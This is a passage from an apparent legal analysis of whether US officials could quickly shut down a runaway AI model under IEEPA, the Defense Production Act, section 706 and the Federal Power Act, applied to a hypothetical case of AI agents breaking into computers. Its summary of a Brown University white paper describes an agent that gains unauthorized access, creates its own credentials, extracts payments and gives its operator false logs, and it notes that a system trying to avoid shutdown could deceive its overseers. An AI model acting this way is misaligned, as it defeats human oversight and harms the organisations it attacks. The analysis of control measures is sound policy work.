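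Relying on foreign customers to establish the foreign interest creates a problem for the government. Those customers mostly send text to a model in the United States and receive text back, and the exemption is more likely to protect that exchange than any other part of the business.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also found that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered imposing the bans only if talks to sell TikTok's US business failed. A developer that had offered to fix its model could make a similar argument against a shutdown order.

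TikTok's lawyers asked for an injunction on September 23, and Judge Nichols granted the first one four days later, hours before the app-store ban was due to start. They had time to ask because the Commerce Department had announced the ban in advance. If an order to shut down an AI model took effect as soon as it was signed, the model would already be offline when a judge first read the request for an injunction.

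### Two standing emergencies

The TikTok order relied on an emergency that Trump had declared 15 months earlier, in Executive Order 13873 of May 2019. The 2019 order concerns foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in America's information and communications technology. It names no country or product, so a president can use it against a new foreign technology without declaring another emergency, as long as the threat is the same.

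The order would be little help against an American model. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it an ill-fitting basis for the Fable restrictions because it was designed for imports and depends on finding a foreign adversary. The order has also worked slowly. The Commerce Department announced the first final ban under its permanent rules, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, in June 2024, five years after the emergency began. Kaspersky could keep selling to new American customers for another month and send updates to existing ones until the end of September.

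The second emergency concerns the electricity that data centers use. On August 26, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14420 on foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system (the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks). He said an attack on the grid would now do more damage, partly because of the growth of data centers and AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the order as a significant expansion of a 2020 order.

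The order restricts buying or installing equipment from suppliers linked to certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026). A transaction is banned only if the Energy Secretary first finds that it poses a serious risk. The Secretary can also require owners to disconnect or remove installed equipment, after considering the effect on reliability and safety. The Energy Department has until December 24 to publish any rules it needs.

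An order to disconnect a Chinese-made transformer could cut power to a data center that depended on it. King & Spalding advises companies developing power supplies for data centers to inventory their equipment. The Secretary would have to find a danger in the transformer itself, rather than in the AI model it powers, and the order does not cover local distribution lines.

### What the tariff ruling changes

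In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, the most ambitious use of the act so far, relying on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that 16 other words separate those two in the statute. He wrote that to regulate something ordinarily means to control it by rules, and that the government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" includes a power to tax.

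The ruling poses little threat to a shutdown order that uses the verbs "block" or "prohibit", and a lawyer drafting one should therefore choose them rather than "regulate". The Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA, and it said that each of the statute's nine verbs authorizes a distinct action. The ruling is a bigger problem for a president who wanted to base a permanent AI licensing system on the word "regulate", although the Court expressly declined to define the word's outer limits. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant".

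The justices did not interpret "any interest", but a president who claimed control over an American company because it had a few foreign shareholders would face some of the same objections. Roberts and two other justices required clear authorization from Congress for a power as consequential as imposing these tariffs, and they refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The three liberal justices reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so that requirement did not have a majority. The decision came about a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs.

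### The test case under IEEPA

The test case fails the statute's first condition because officials know of no foreign source for the threat. Break-ins at companies abroad would not change this, because the statute requires the source of the threat, rather than its victims, to be foreign.

The president might declare an emergency anyway, perhaps arguing that hostile governments could take advantage of the agents. A judge would be reluctant to question that. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania accepted that courts may be unable to review the declaration of an emergency but held that they can review whether the resulting action stays within the statute. The developer would therefore challenge the order itself, and on these facts it would probably win by arguing that there is no foreign interest in its model or rented servers.

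The developer might not win before midnight, though. The president could declare the emergency and block the developer's property in one document. The compute operator is willing to obey a valid order, and would face penalties for refusing and have legal protection for complying. Even if the order's legal basis were weak, the model could be offline within hours and stay offline until a judge intervened days later. In court, the government could show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the developer. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, argues that judges should defer most to restrictions that keep adversaries from gaining an advantage. An order about a faulty American model would have a weak claim to that deference.

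An order limited to foreign customers' accounts would be easier to defend but would leave the agents running for everyone else. The president could also demand records of dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and these would probably include logs of foreign customers' use. He would have more trouble demanding logs of purely American use, and he could not confiscate the weights.

Officials would be in a stronger position if investigators found during the evening that a customer in Russia was directing the agents. The threat would then have a foreign source, and officials could freeze the customer's account immediately. They would still have no clear power over the model itself, and the freeze would not stop the agents if they no longer needed the account to keep working.

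## The Defense Production Act (US)

Unlike IEEPA, the Defense Production Act (DPA) requires neither a foreign threat nor a foreign interest in property. A president can use it against a wholly American company without declaring an emergency. But a shutdown order would have to rely on the Act's rarely used allocation power, and Congress wrote the Act to increase supply. The Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

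### What the Act can compel

The Act's compulsory powers are in Title I. Government buyers routinely use one of these, the priority power, to put a "rating" on a contract, which moves the contract ahead of unrated work. A rated order for computing power would displace a developer's model only if the data center could not serve both.

Commerce Department regulations normally give a company a week or more to accept or reject a rated order, but officials can shorten this to six hours for an order that responds to an emergency. The company can refuse on certain grounds, such as not supplying the item or service, although Rozenshtein notes that Commerce can override that refusal.

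The allocation power covers materials, services and facilities, and the regulations provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside reserves capacity for expected government orders. An allotment caps the amount that may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to take an action or refrain from one. The Act's definition of "facilities" covers almost any building except farms, places of worship and private homes, so it includes data centers.

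The Act sets a broad test for issuing an order. The president must consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the Act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems, including computer systems, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. Stopping AI agents that had broken into a power company's network would therefore count as national defense. Stopping agents that had broken into a small software firm might not, unless officials could show that the agents were likely to reach critical infrastructure next.

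A 2012 executive order divides the president's Title I powers among cabinet members. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must first determine in writing that a program is necessary for national defense. The Commerce Secretary can then allocate most industrial resources, including computing. An order to a data center would normally need action by two cabinet members, though the president could issue it alone.

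Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. A company that obeys is not liable for damages its compliance causes, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

### Whether allocation includes a power to stop

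A government lawyer could use an order reserving computing capacity to shut down a model. If the Department of Homeland Security wanted computing power to trace the agents' break-ins, the Commerce Department could order the compute operator to set aside every server the developer rents. The order would leave no servers for the model without having to mention it.

The regulations offer a more direct route. They say that an allocation directive can, among other things, require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. Commerce wrote this language long before anyone wanted to shut down an AI model, but it nearly describes a shutdown order.

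The US government has also used allocation powers to stop lawful business activity. In 1942, Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt an allocation power with nearly the same wording as the DPA's, and that October the War Production Board used it to order most American gold mines to close. In October 1950, weeks after the DPA became law, the National Production Authority banned builders from starting construction on buildings for amusement and recreation. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the DPA to stop companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval.

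In all of these cases, however, officials stopped one activity to save something scarce for another. The War Production Board wanted the gold miners and their machinery to produce copper and other metals, and FEMA wanted the masks for American hospitals. Nobody thought gold or masks were dangerous. None of these precedents covers the test case, in which the government wants the model to stop and has no use for the servers.

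The rest of the legal framework also concerns supply. Under the regulations, officials may use allocation only for shortages that priority orders cannot solve without serious disruption, and they are not to make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Title I's ban on hoarding is also meant to keep scarce goods in circulation. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition, that the president find a material scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The statute requires this finding for orders that control a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so an order to one data center may not need it. Still, the requirement shows that Congress had shortages in mind.

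A developer's lawyers could also argue that when Congress wanted the president to be able to stop something under the DPA, it said so explicitly, but didn't in Title I. The Act's foreign investment section, for example, lets the president "suspend or prohibit" a transaction that threatens national security. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It would be odd if Title I's power to allocate facilities still let officials take one over.

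The developer has the better argument when stopping the model is the government's only aim. The government's position is much stronger if it really needs the computing power and the shutdown is a side effect. Officials could not easily fake such a need. If Homeland Security needed only a tenth of the servers but Commerce reserved all of them, or if the reserved servers sat idle, a judge would probably see the reservation as a pretext.

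### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government has threatened a frontier developer with the DPA once, in February 2026, and its aim was to broaden the use of the developer's models rather than restrict it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those limits. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

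Hegseth did not say publicly which power he would use. Rozenshtein thought it was probably Title I, and that the strength of the government's case would depend on whether it was asking for an existing product or a new one. If the government wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument was sure to win. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power, which lets the president set "conditions", arguably favored the government.

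An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the DPA can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and did not. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. However, the FBI was relying on a general statute that helps courts enforce their orders, while the DPA contains an express power to compel.

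This disagreement would matter in a loss-of-control emergency because officials might want the developer to repair the model as well as stop it. Retraining a model to stop its agents from attacking other computers could count as making a new product, just as removing its safeguards could. An order to switch the model off would not require a new product, but it would be further from the Act's purpose because it would not require any product at all.

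Anthropic did not accept the terms by the deadline, and the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the DPA. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The two approaches were hard to reconcile because, as Rozenshtein pointed out before the deadline, a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the label treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

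As a result, no court considered what the Act could compel. Baker has observed that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power is available. The Act's availability did not have that effect here, but the export-control order in June took effect immediately and led the same company to make substantial concessions.

### Recent uses and the December 11 deadline

The Trump administration has since used the Act mainly to spend money on energy. In April 2026, the president issued several determinations under Title III, which funds loans, purchases and subsidies. One declared natural gas capacity critical to defense operations, and another covered transformers and transmission lines. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes some of the resulting funding, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New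 York. In October, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

Title III does not compel anyone, since a company can turn the money down. The determinations show how broadly a president can interpret "national defense", but a finding that supports a pipeline subsidy does not authorize an order to a data center.

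Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for only months at a time. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them that November until the end of January 2026. The annual defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress prevented another lapse in September by extending the Act again in a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces the September date with December 11 and makes no other change to the Act. The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

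Officials can therefore still issue Title I orders today, but perhaps not after next Friday. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that in late November Congress still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another stopgap by the deadline. Either could extend the Act again, but the Act would lapse if the spending deal omitted an extension.

During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not make new awards under the Act, but contractors generally continued work that the government had already funded, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. If the Act lapsed again, officials could not issue priority or allocation orders. It is less clear whether an existing order keeping servers from a developer would remain in force, and the developer would argue that it had ended with the Act. Four provisions do not expire, including the protection for companies that comply and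 the review of foreign investment, but none could replace the allocation power.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal that would narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the DPA to September 2031, but allow priority and allocation orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The new condition would not slow down a determined president much, since he could declare a national emergency the same day, but cabinet secretaries could no longer start the process on their own.

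### Applying the Act to the test case

If the agents were attacking critical infrastructure, or seemed about to, officials in the test case could meet the trigger even though the developer, its servers and the attackers' known targets were all American.

Officials would do best to send the compute operator an allocation directive rather than a rated order, which the operator could take until midnight to answer and might then have valid grounds to refuse. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that tracing and containing the break-ins was necessary for national defense, and the Commerce Secretary would reserve the developer's rented servers for that work. The operator is willing to obey a valid order and would have legal protection if it did, so the model could be offline by midnight. The operator's other customers could keep their service.

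The reservation would be easier to defend if investigators used the servers. But they would have to copy the logs first, because new work could overwrite the records they needed.

The directive would not affect the copy of the weights in the developer's own storage. To stop the developer from running that copy elsewhere, officials would have to order it directly not to use its own model, with no competing need for the computers to justify the order. The Act supports this kind of order least. The developer, which already disputes the emergency, might ignore the order and risk prosecution.

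Title I would not clearly let officials take the weights either, because the Act's requisition power expired in 1953. To get the logs, they would do better to use the Act's separate information-gathering power, which President Biden used to require AI companies to report on their training and testing.

The developer could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order over the weekend. It would argue that the government had no shortage of computing power and had reserved the servers only to take the model offline. The judge's decision could depend on what investigators were running on the servers when the judge asked.

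December 11 is itself a Friday. If the emergency happened that evening and Congress had not renewed the Act, officials would sign an order under a power that was about to expire.

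## US powers over communications networks and electricity supply

If a developer refuses to stop its model, the government could try to cut the data center's network connections or electricity. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities, but he can close wired networks only during a war or a threat of war. The federal electricity statutes let officials issue emergency orders within hours, but Congress wrote them to keep power flowing. Officials might do better to seek an emergency court order, if they can reach a judge in time.

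### Closing radio stations and wires

Section 706 sets different triggers for radio and for wires. Under subsection (c), which covers radio, the president must proclaim that there is a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other ...", and must judge action necessary for national security or defense. He can then close any radio station, have its equipment removed, or let a government department use it.

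This trigger would be easy to meet in an AI emergency, and a president could then close mobile phone networks or satellite internet links. But closing a large data center's radio equipment would barely affect an AI model running there, because nearly all of the center's traffic travels through fiber-optic cables.

Subsection (c) also lets the president close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, but only if they are suitable as navigational aids from more than five miles away. Computer chips emit radiation in that range, but a server would not work as a navigational aid. Congress clarified this part of the section in 1951, when it worried that enemies could use American transmitters to navigate.

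Subsection (d), which Congress added in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, covers wire communication. The president can close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or put it under a government department's control, but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The president could therefore close a radio station, but not a fiber-optic cable, in response to a hurricane or a purely domestic loss of control of an AI system.

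The president's power over wire communications ends six months after the war or threat of war ends. The law also lets Congress set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. That provision may be unenforceable, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use such resolutions to bypass the president's veto.

The section requires no notice or hearing. A 2012 executive order delegates most of the work to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the president must first issue the proclamation himself. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, a trivial sum for a cloud provider. Individuals can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

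Subsection (e) provides for compensation for the government's "use or control" of a facility. The president decides the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. The subsection does not mention facilities that the president only orders closed, as in a shutdown. It also leaves open whether the Constitution would require payment in that case.

### Is a data center a facility for wire communication?

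Even in a war, the government would have to show that subsection (d) covers data centers. The *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable between the points of origin and reception. The definition also includes facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", such as those for receiving and forwarding messages.

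The government could reasonably argue that these words cover data centers. A user's question reaches the data center by cable and the answer leaves the same way, and the building is full of equipment that receives and forwards data. The Supreme Court has also read the definition broadly. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), it held that the definition covered cable television, which few people could have foreseen when Congress wrote it in 1934.

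The developer would reply that its servers mostly compute. Equipment is "incidental" to a transmission if it helps the message get through, but a data center sends and receives data to support its computing. A 2005 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, *American Library Association v. FCC*, supports this argument. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required television makers to include technology that limited copying of programs. The court held that the commission had no authority over what a television did with a program after receiving it, because the set was no longer taking part in a transmission. A server computing an answer is likewise processing a message it has already received.

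The case concerned the FCC's power to make rules rather than the president's power in war, and a judge might read the same definition more broadly when the country is under attack. But a judge would probably not read it to cover every computer with a cable connection, because the president could then close almost every office and hospital in the country.

Under the narrower reading, the definition would cover only part of a data center. It would include the fiber-optic lines, the routers that direct traffic and the rooms where carriers connect their networks, and probably a cloud provider's own cables between its sites. The servers doing inference would probably fall outside it. A wartime president could therefore disconnect a data center under section 706 but would have a weak basis for ordering anyone to turn off a model running there. Disconnecting the whole building would also cut off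 every other customer in it.

### The "internet kill switch" debate

Congress last seriously debated this power in 2010 and 2011. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and require operators of the most important infrastructure to take protective measures, initially for 30 days. Critics called this an "internet kill switch".

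The bill's sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a cruder power. They argued that their bill would give him a more precise one, because officials would have to choose the least disruptive measures feasible. A Senate committee approved the bill that month, but it never became law.

The argument became harder to win after Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests in January 2011. In February, the sponsors introduced a new version, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which stated that no federal officer had authority to "shut down the Internet" under either the bill or section 706. That version also failed, so Congress neither replaced nor limited the section 706 power.

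In 2020, Senator Rand Paul and Representative Tulsi Gabbard led another attempt, the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have removed the president's powers to close or take over communications facilities, but Congress did not pass it. According to the version of the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* checked in April 2026, Congress last amended the section in 1951 and has since only renumbered it.

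Both sides in these debates assumed that section 706 might cover the internet. This is plausible for the cables, but no court has tested it. The failed bills don't help much in interpreting the section, since Congress rejected proposals from both sides.

### The power to keep electricity flowing

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the Energy Department's main emergency power over the grid. It applies during a war, or when officials determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The text gives the power to a commission, but the Energy Secretary now exercises it and can issue an order without notice or a hearing.

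An order can require temporary connections between facilities, and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The list does not include disconnecting a customer. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

A government lawyer could argue that the power to order electricity delivered must include the power to withhold it, since in a shortage officials can supply a hospital only by supplying someone else less. The Energy Department has come close to this position. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes orders that let grid operators make large customers, including data centers, switch to their own backup generators. The department started issuing them during a storm in January. Between May and July it issued six such orders for two operators,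 PJM Interconnection and Southwest Power Pool, whose territories together cover parts of 30 states.

In early July, PJM warned data centers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Neither operator had used the authority by the time of Hoplamazian's report later that month.

These orders are useful precedents for disconnecting a data center from the grid, but poor ones for shutting down its computers. They are meant to save electricity for other customers while the data center keeps running on its own generators. An order to stop a model would have to cut off both grid and generator power, and there would be no electricity shortage to justify it.

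Regulators are also cautious about imposing power cuts on data centers, even when electricity is scarce. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

The courts have started to limit section 202(c) too. On September 11, three federal appeals judges ruled against the Energy Department over the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which the department had kept open with six consecutive orders. McKay (2026), in *Judges Rule Trump Can't Just Make Up An Emergency*, describes the ruling as a rejection of the claimed emergency. An Energy Secretary who invented a shortage to cut power to a data center would probably lose in court as well. But the Campbell ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, and a ruling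 that slow would come far too late to matter in a shutdown.

*The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes the Campbell orders as part of a wider shift of control over the grid from expert agencies to the president. It connects that shift to recent Supreme Court decisions on emergency powers and statutory interpretation. After the tariff ruling, a judge would be especially reluctant to read the word "delivery" as granting a power to disconnect customers.

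### Grid security emergencies

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The Energy Department's explanation in the Federal Register (2018) lists four possible causes of a "grid security emergency": a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse and a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun).

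The U.S. Code sets two conditions for a cyberattack. A malicious electronic act must be capable of disrupting devices or networks essential to the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, and the disruption must significantly harm that reliability. Imminent danger is enough, so officials need not wait for a blackout. An attack by AI agents on a power company's control systems might qualify, but the theft of customer records alone would not.

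If nobody told the agents to attack the grid, the developer could argue that the attack was an accident and therefore not "malicious". The government would answer that breaking into a control system is malicious whatever the developer wanted. Congress probably did not consider the question in 2015. The government would probably win, because a ruling for the developer would leave the grid without this protection against an attack that looked the same to the power company as a deliberate one.

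The president first issues a written directive that identifies the emergency. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever measures he judges necessary to "protect or restore the reliability" of the infrastructure, without notice or a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary needs a new presidential directive each time he renews it.

eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) sets out what happens between the two signatures. A council inside the Energy Department holds at least one emergency meeting and sends the Secretary its recommendations. Officials then try to consult power companies, other federal agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico, as far as time allows. The Secretary can skip these steps if the emergency requires it, so the whole process could take only hours.

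This power is not limited to supplying electricity, as section 202(c) is, or to foreign-made equipment, as Executive Order 14420 is. The Secretary can direct an order to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center that draws its power from the high-voltage network is arguably a user. If its servers were the source of the attack, the Secretary could order the local utility to disconnect it. He could also order the data center to shut down only the servers responsible, which would spare its other customers. The text does not rule out such an order, but the Secretary would have to show that it protected the grid, not just hospitals or banks.

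A company that objects to an order can ask the Secretary of Energy to reconsider it, and the Secretary can suspend the order while deciding. The Federal Power Act normally requires a company to make this request before going to court. The department has 30 days to respond, so the order could expire before an answer is due.

### The Brown University study

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop a dangerous AI system by cutting its power. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The white paper, published on October 28 by a team led by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan, focuses on sites where models are in use, which are more numerous and harder to spot than the huge sites where companies train them.

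They rank the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer or the company using the model |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its access rights | Developer or cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
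| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Carriers, internet exchanges or the building's operator |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government |

Any of these steps could fail for technical reasons, since officials may not know where the system is running or may not control all the equipment it depends on. Legal obstacles start to matter on the fourth rung, when officials need someone outside the developer to act. If the data center's operator refuses, a court order can compel it to act, but that takes time. On the fifth rung, officials would have to get many private companies to act, using powers that Colgan and colleagues consider ill-suited, untested or both, a description that fits Section 706 well.

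Officials would use the last option only if the others had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have compromised the developer's controls, or people might take too long to agree that there was an emergency. These failures could easily occur together, because a capable system trying to avoid shutdown could deceive the people responsible for ordering it.

The white paper focuses mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, and it gives a detailed example. It does not base its argument on a threat to civilization, because officials might ignore the law in that situation.

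In the example, a developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its servers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

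The Brown example is harder than the June 2026 dispute, in which Anthropic could withdraw its own models. An order to the developer would achieve nothing, even if the developer was willing to obey. The firm could stop the agent if it believed the warning, but it would see nothing wrong in its own records. Officials might then have to turn to the data center.

Electricity rules would give officials little help. Utilities can ordinarily disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports a white paper's finding that the rules do not cover urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. Their drafters did not anticipate that activity inside a data center could endanger people thousands of miles away.

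A legal power to disconnect a data center from the grid might not be enough to shut it down. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, switched to backup power after a fault on a high-voltage line, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. In July 2026, a group of facilities in the region again switched to backup power, removing about 3% of demand from the regional grid operator, PJM, as Hoplamazian reports, and voltage disturbances reached Chicago.

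Those data centers switched to backup power to protect their equipment, and no one was trying to shut them down. But the events show that a disconnected site can keep working, and that disconnecting several large sites at once could destabilize the grid for other users. Backup generators eventually need more fuel, so cutting the grid connection might still shut a site down after a few days. Some sites also have their own power plants. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion. Officials would therefore need a separate order covering the turbines or their gas supply.

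The paper therefore calls disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". It describes going to court as the realistic way to force a shutdown if private companies will not act voluntarily. It also criticizes current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

The paper's main finding about electricity law seems right for most emergencies. Section 215A may be an exception when the AI system is attacking the grid, since the president and the Energy Secretary could sign an order the same evening. The section would not cover agents that attack only hospitals, however serious the harm.

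### Asking a court to stop a system

A temporary restraining order is a judge's emergency command to do or stop doing something until both sides can argue their case properly. To get one in federal court, the applicant generally has to show that it will probably win the case and probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest.

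A judge can issue the order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that serious harm would happen before that side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must describe any efforts to give notice, or explain why notice should not be required. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. After that, the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice and usually a hearing.

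By law, federal courts are always open for urgent requests, so a judge can sign an order on a Friday night. The applicant still has to prepare the evidence and find an available judge. The judge in the TikTok case took four days to rule.

There are good precedents for using restraining orders against dangerous software. In February 2010, Microsoft got an order that took 277 internet domains offline through VeriSign, the company that managed them. Criminals were using the domains to control Waledac, a network of infected computers. In April 2011, the Justice Department got a restraining order against a similar network, Coreflood. That order let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own and send infected computers a command to stop running the malicious program.

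The people behind the Waledac and Coreflood botnets were anonymous criminals who did not want to appear in court. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, would send lawyers immediately and could plausibly tell the judge that millions of people used its product lawfully.

An applicant also needs a legal claim, and the choice depends on who is suing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims seek injunctions if they have suffered certain kinds of harm, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year. A company whose computers the agents had entered could probably show such harm. It would be harder to show that the developer broke the law, because the Act generally punishes knowing or intentional conduct. A developer that had lost control of its agents would say that it did not intend the break-ins. That defense would be weaker if the developer chose to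 keep the model running after someone had shown it the break-ins.

The Justice Department can use separate statutes to seek injunctions against continuing fraud or illegal interception of communications, as it did against the Coreflood botnet. It might also sue without relying on a specific statute. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to seek a court order ending a rail strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. But the case is old and controversial, and a judge today might prefer a claim authorized by Congress.

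The government also has a practical advantage over a private victim. Federal rules normally require an applicant to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the court order turns out to be wrong, but they exempt the federal government. A small hacked company could hardly cover the losses of a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, although judges have some freedom to set a lower amount.

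A restraining order against the developer binds its employees, its agents and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps the developer violate it. The applicant can avoid arguments about whether a compute operator is "helping" by leaving its servers on if it names the operator as a defendant too. The government could also rely on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts enforce their orders, which the FBI used against Apple. In 1977, the Supreme Court approved an order under that statute requiring a telephone company to help with an investigation, though the company had done nothing wrong.

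The federal government may sometimes want a data center to keep running. In June 2026, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines that powered one of its data centers. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). A judge would take such a statement seriously when weighing the public interest. If a hacked hospital sued a developer with military contracts, the government might oppose the hospital's request.

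In November 2026, four nonprofits filed a much broader lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to freeze frontier AI development, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs*. The groups argue that the companies are violating California law because they cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

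The nonprofits' suit relies on California's ban on unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult to show for nonprofits worried about a future disaster. California's attorney general does not have to show such a loss and could bring a similar case in an actual emergency. The nonprofits' suit is a poor guide to how quickly a court would act in an emergency, because they are asking a judge to restrain a whole industry on the basis of predicted harm. A hacked company could point to one developer and ongoing break-ins.

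### Networks, electricity and courts in the test case

Section 706 would be almost useless in the test case. The president could proclaim a national emergency by six o'clock, but that would give him power only over radio. To shut down the data center's cables, he would have to proclaim a threat of war, and officials know of no foreign government behind the attacks. A judge might hesitate to question such a proclamation, but it would be hard to defend without a known enemy. Even a valid order would only disconnect the data center, and the model would keep running inside it.

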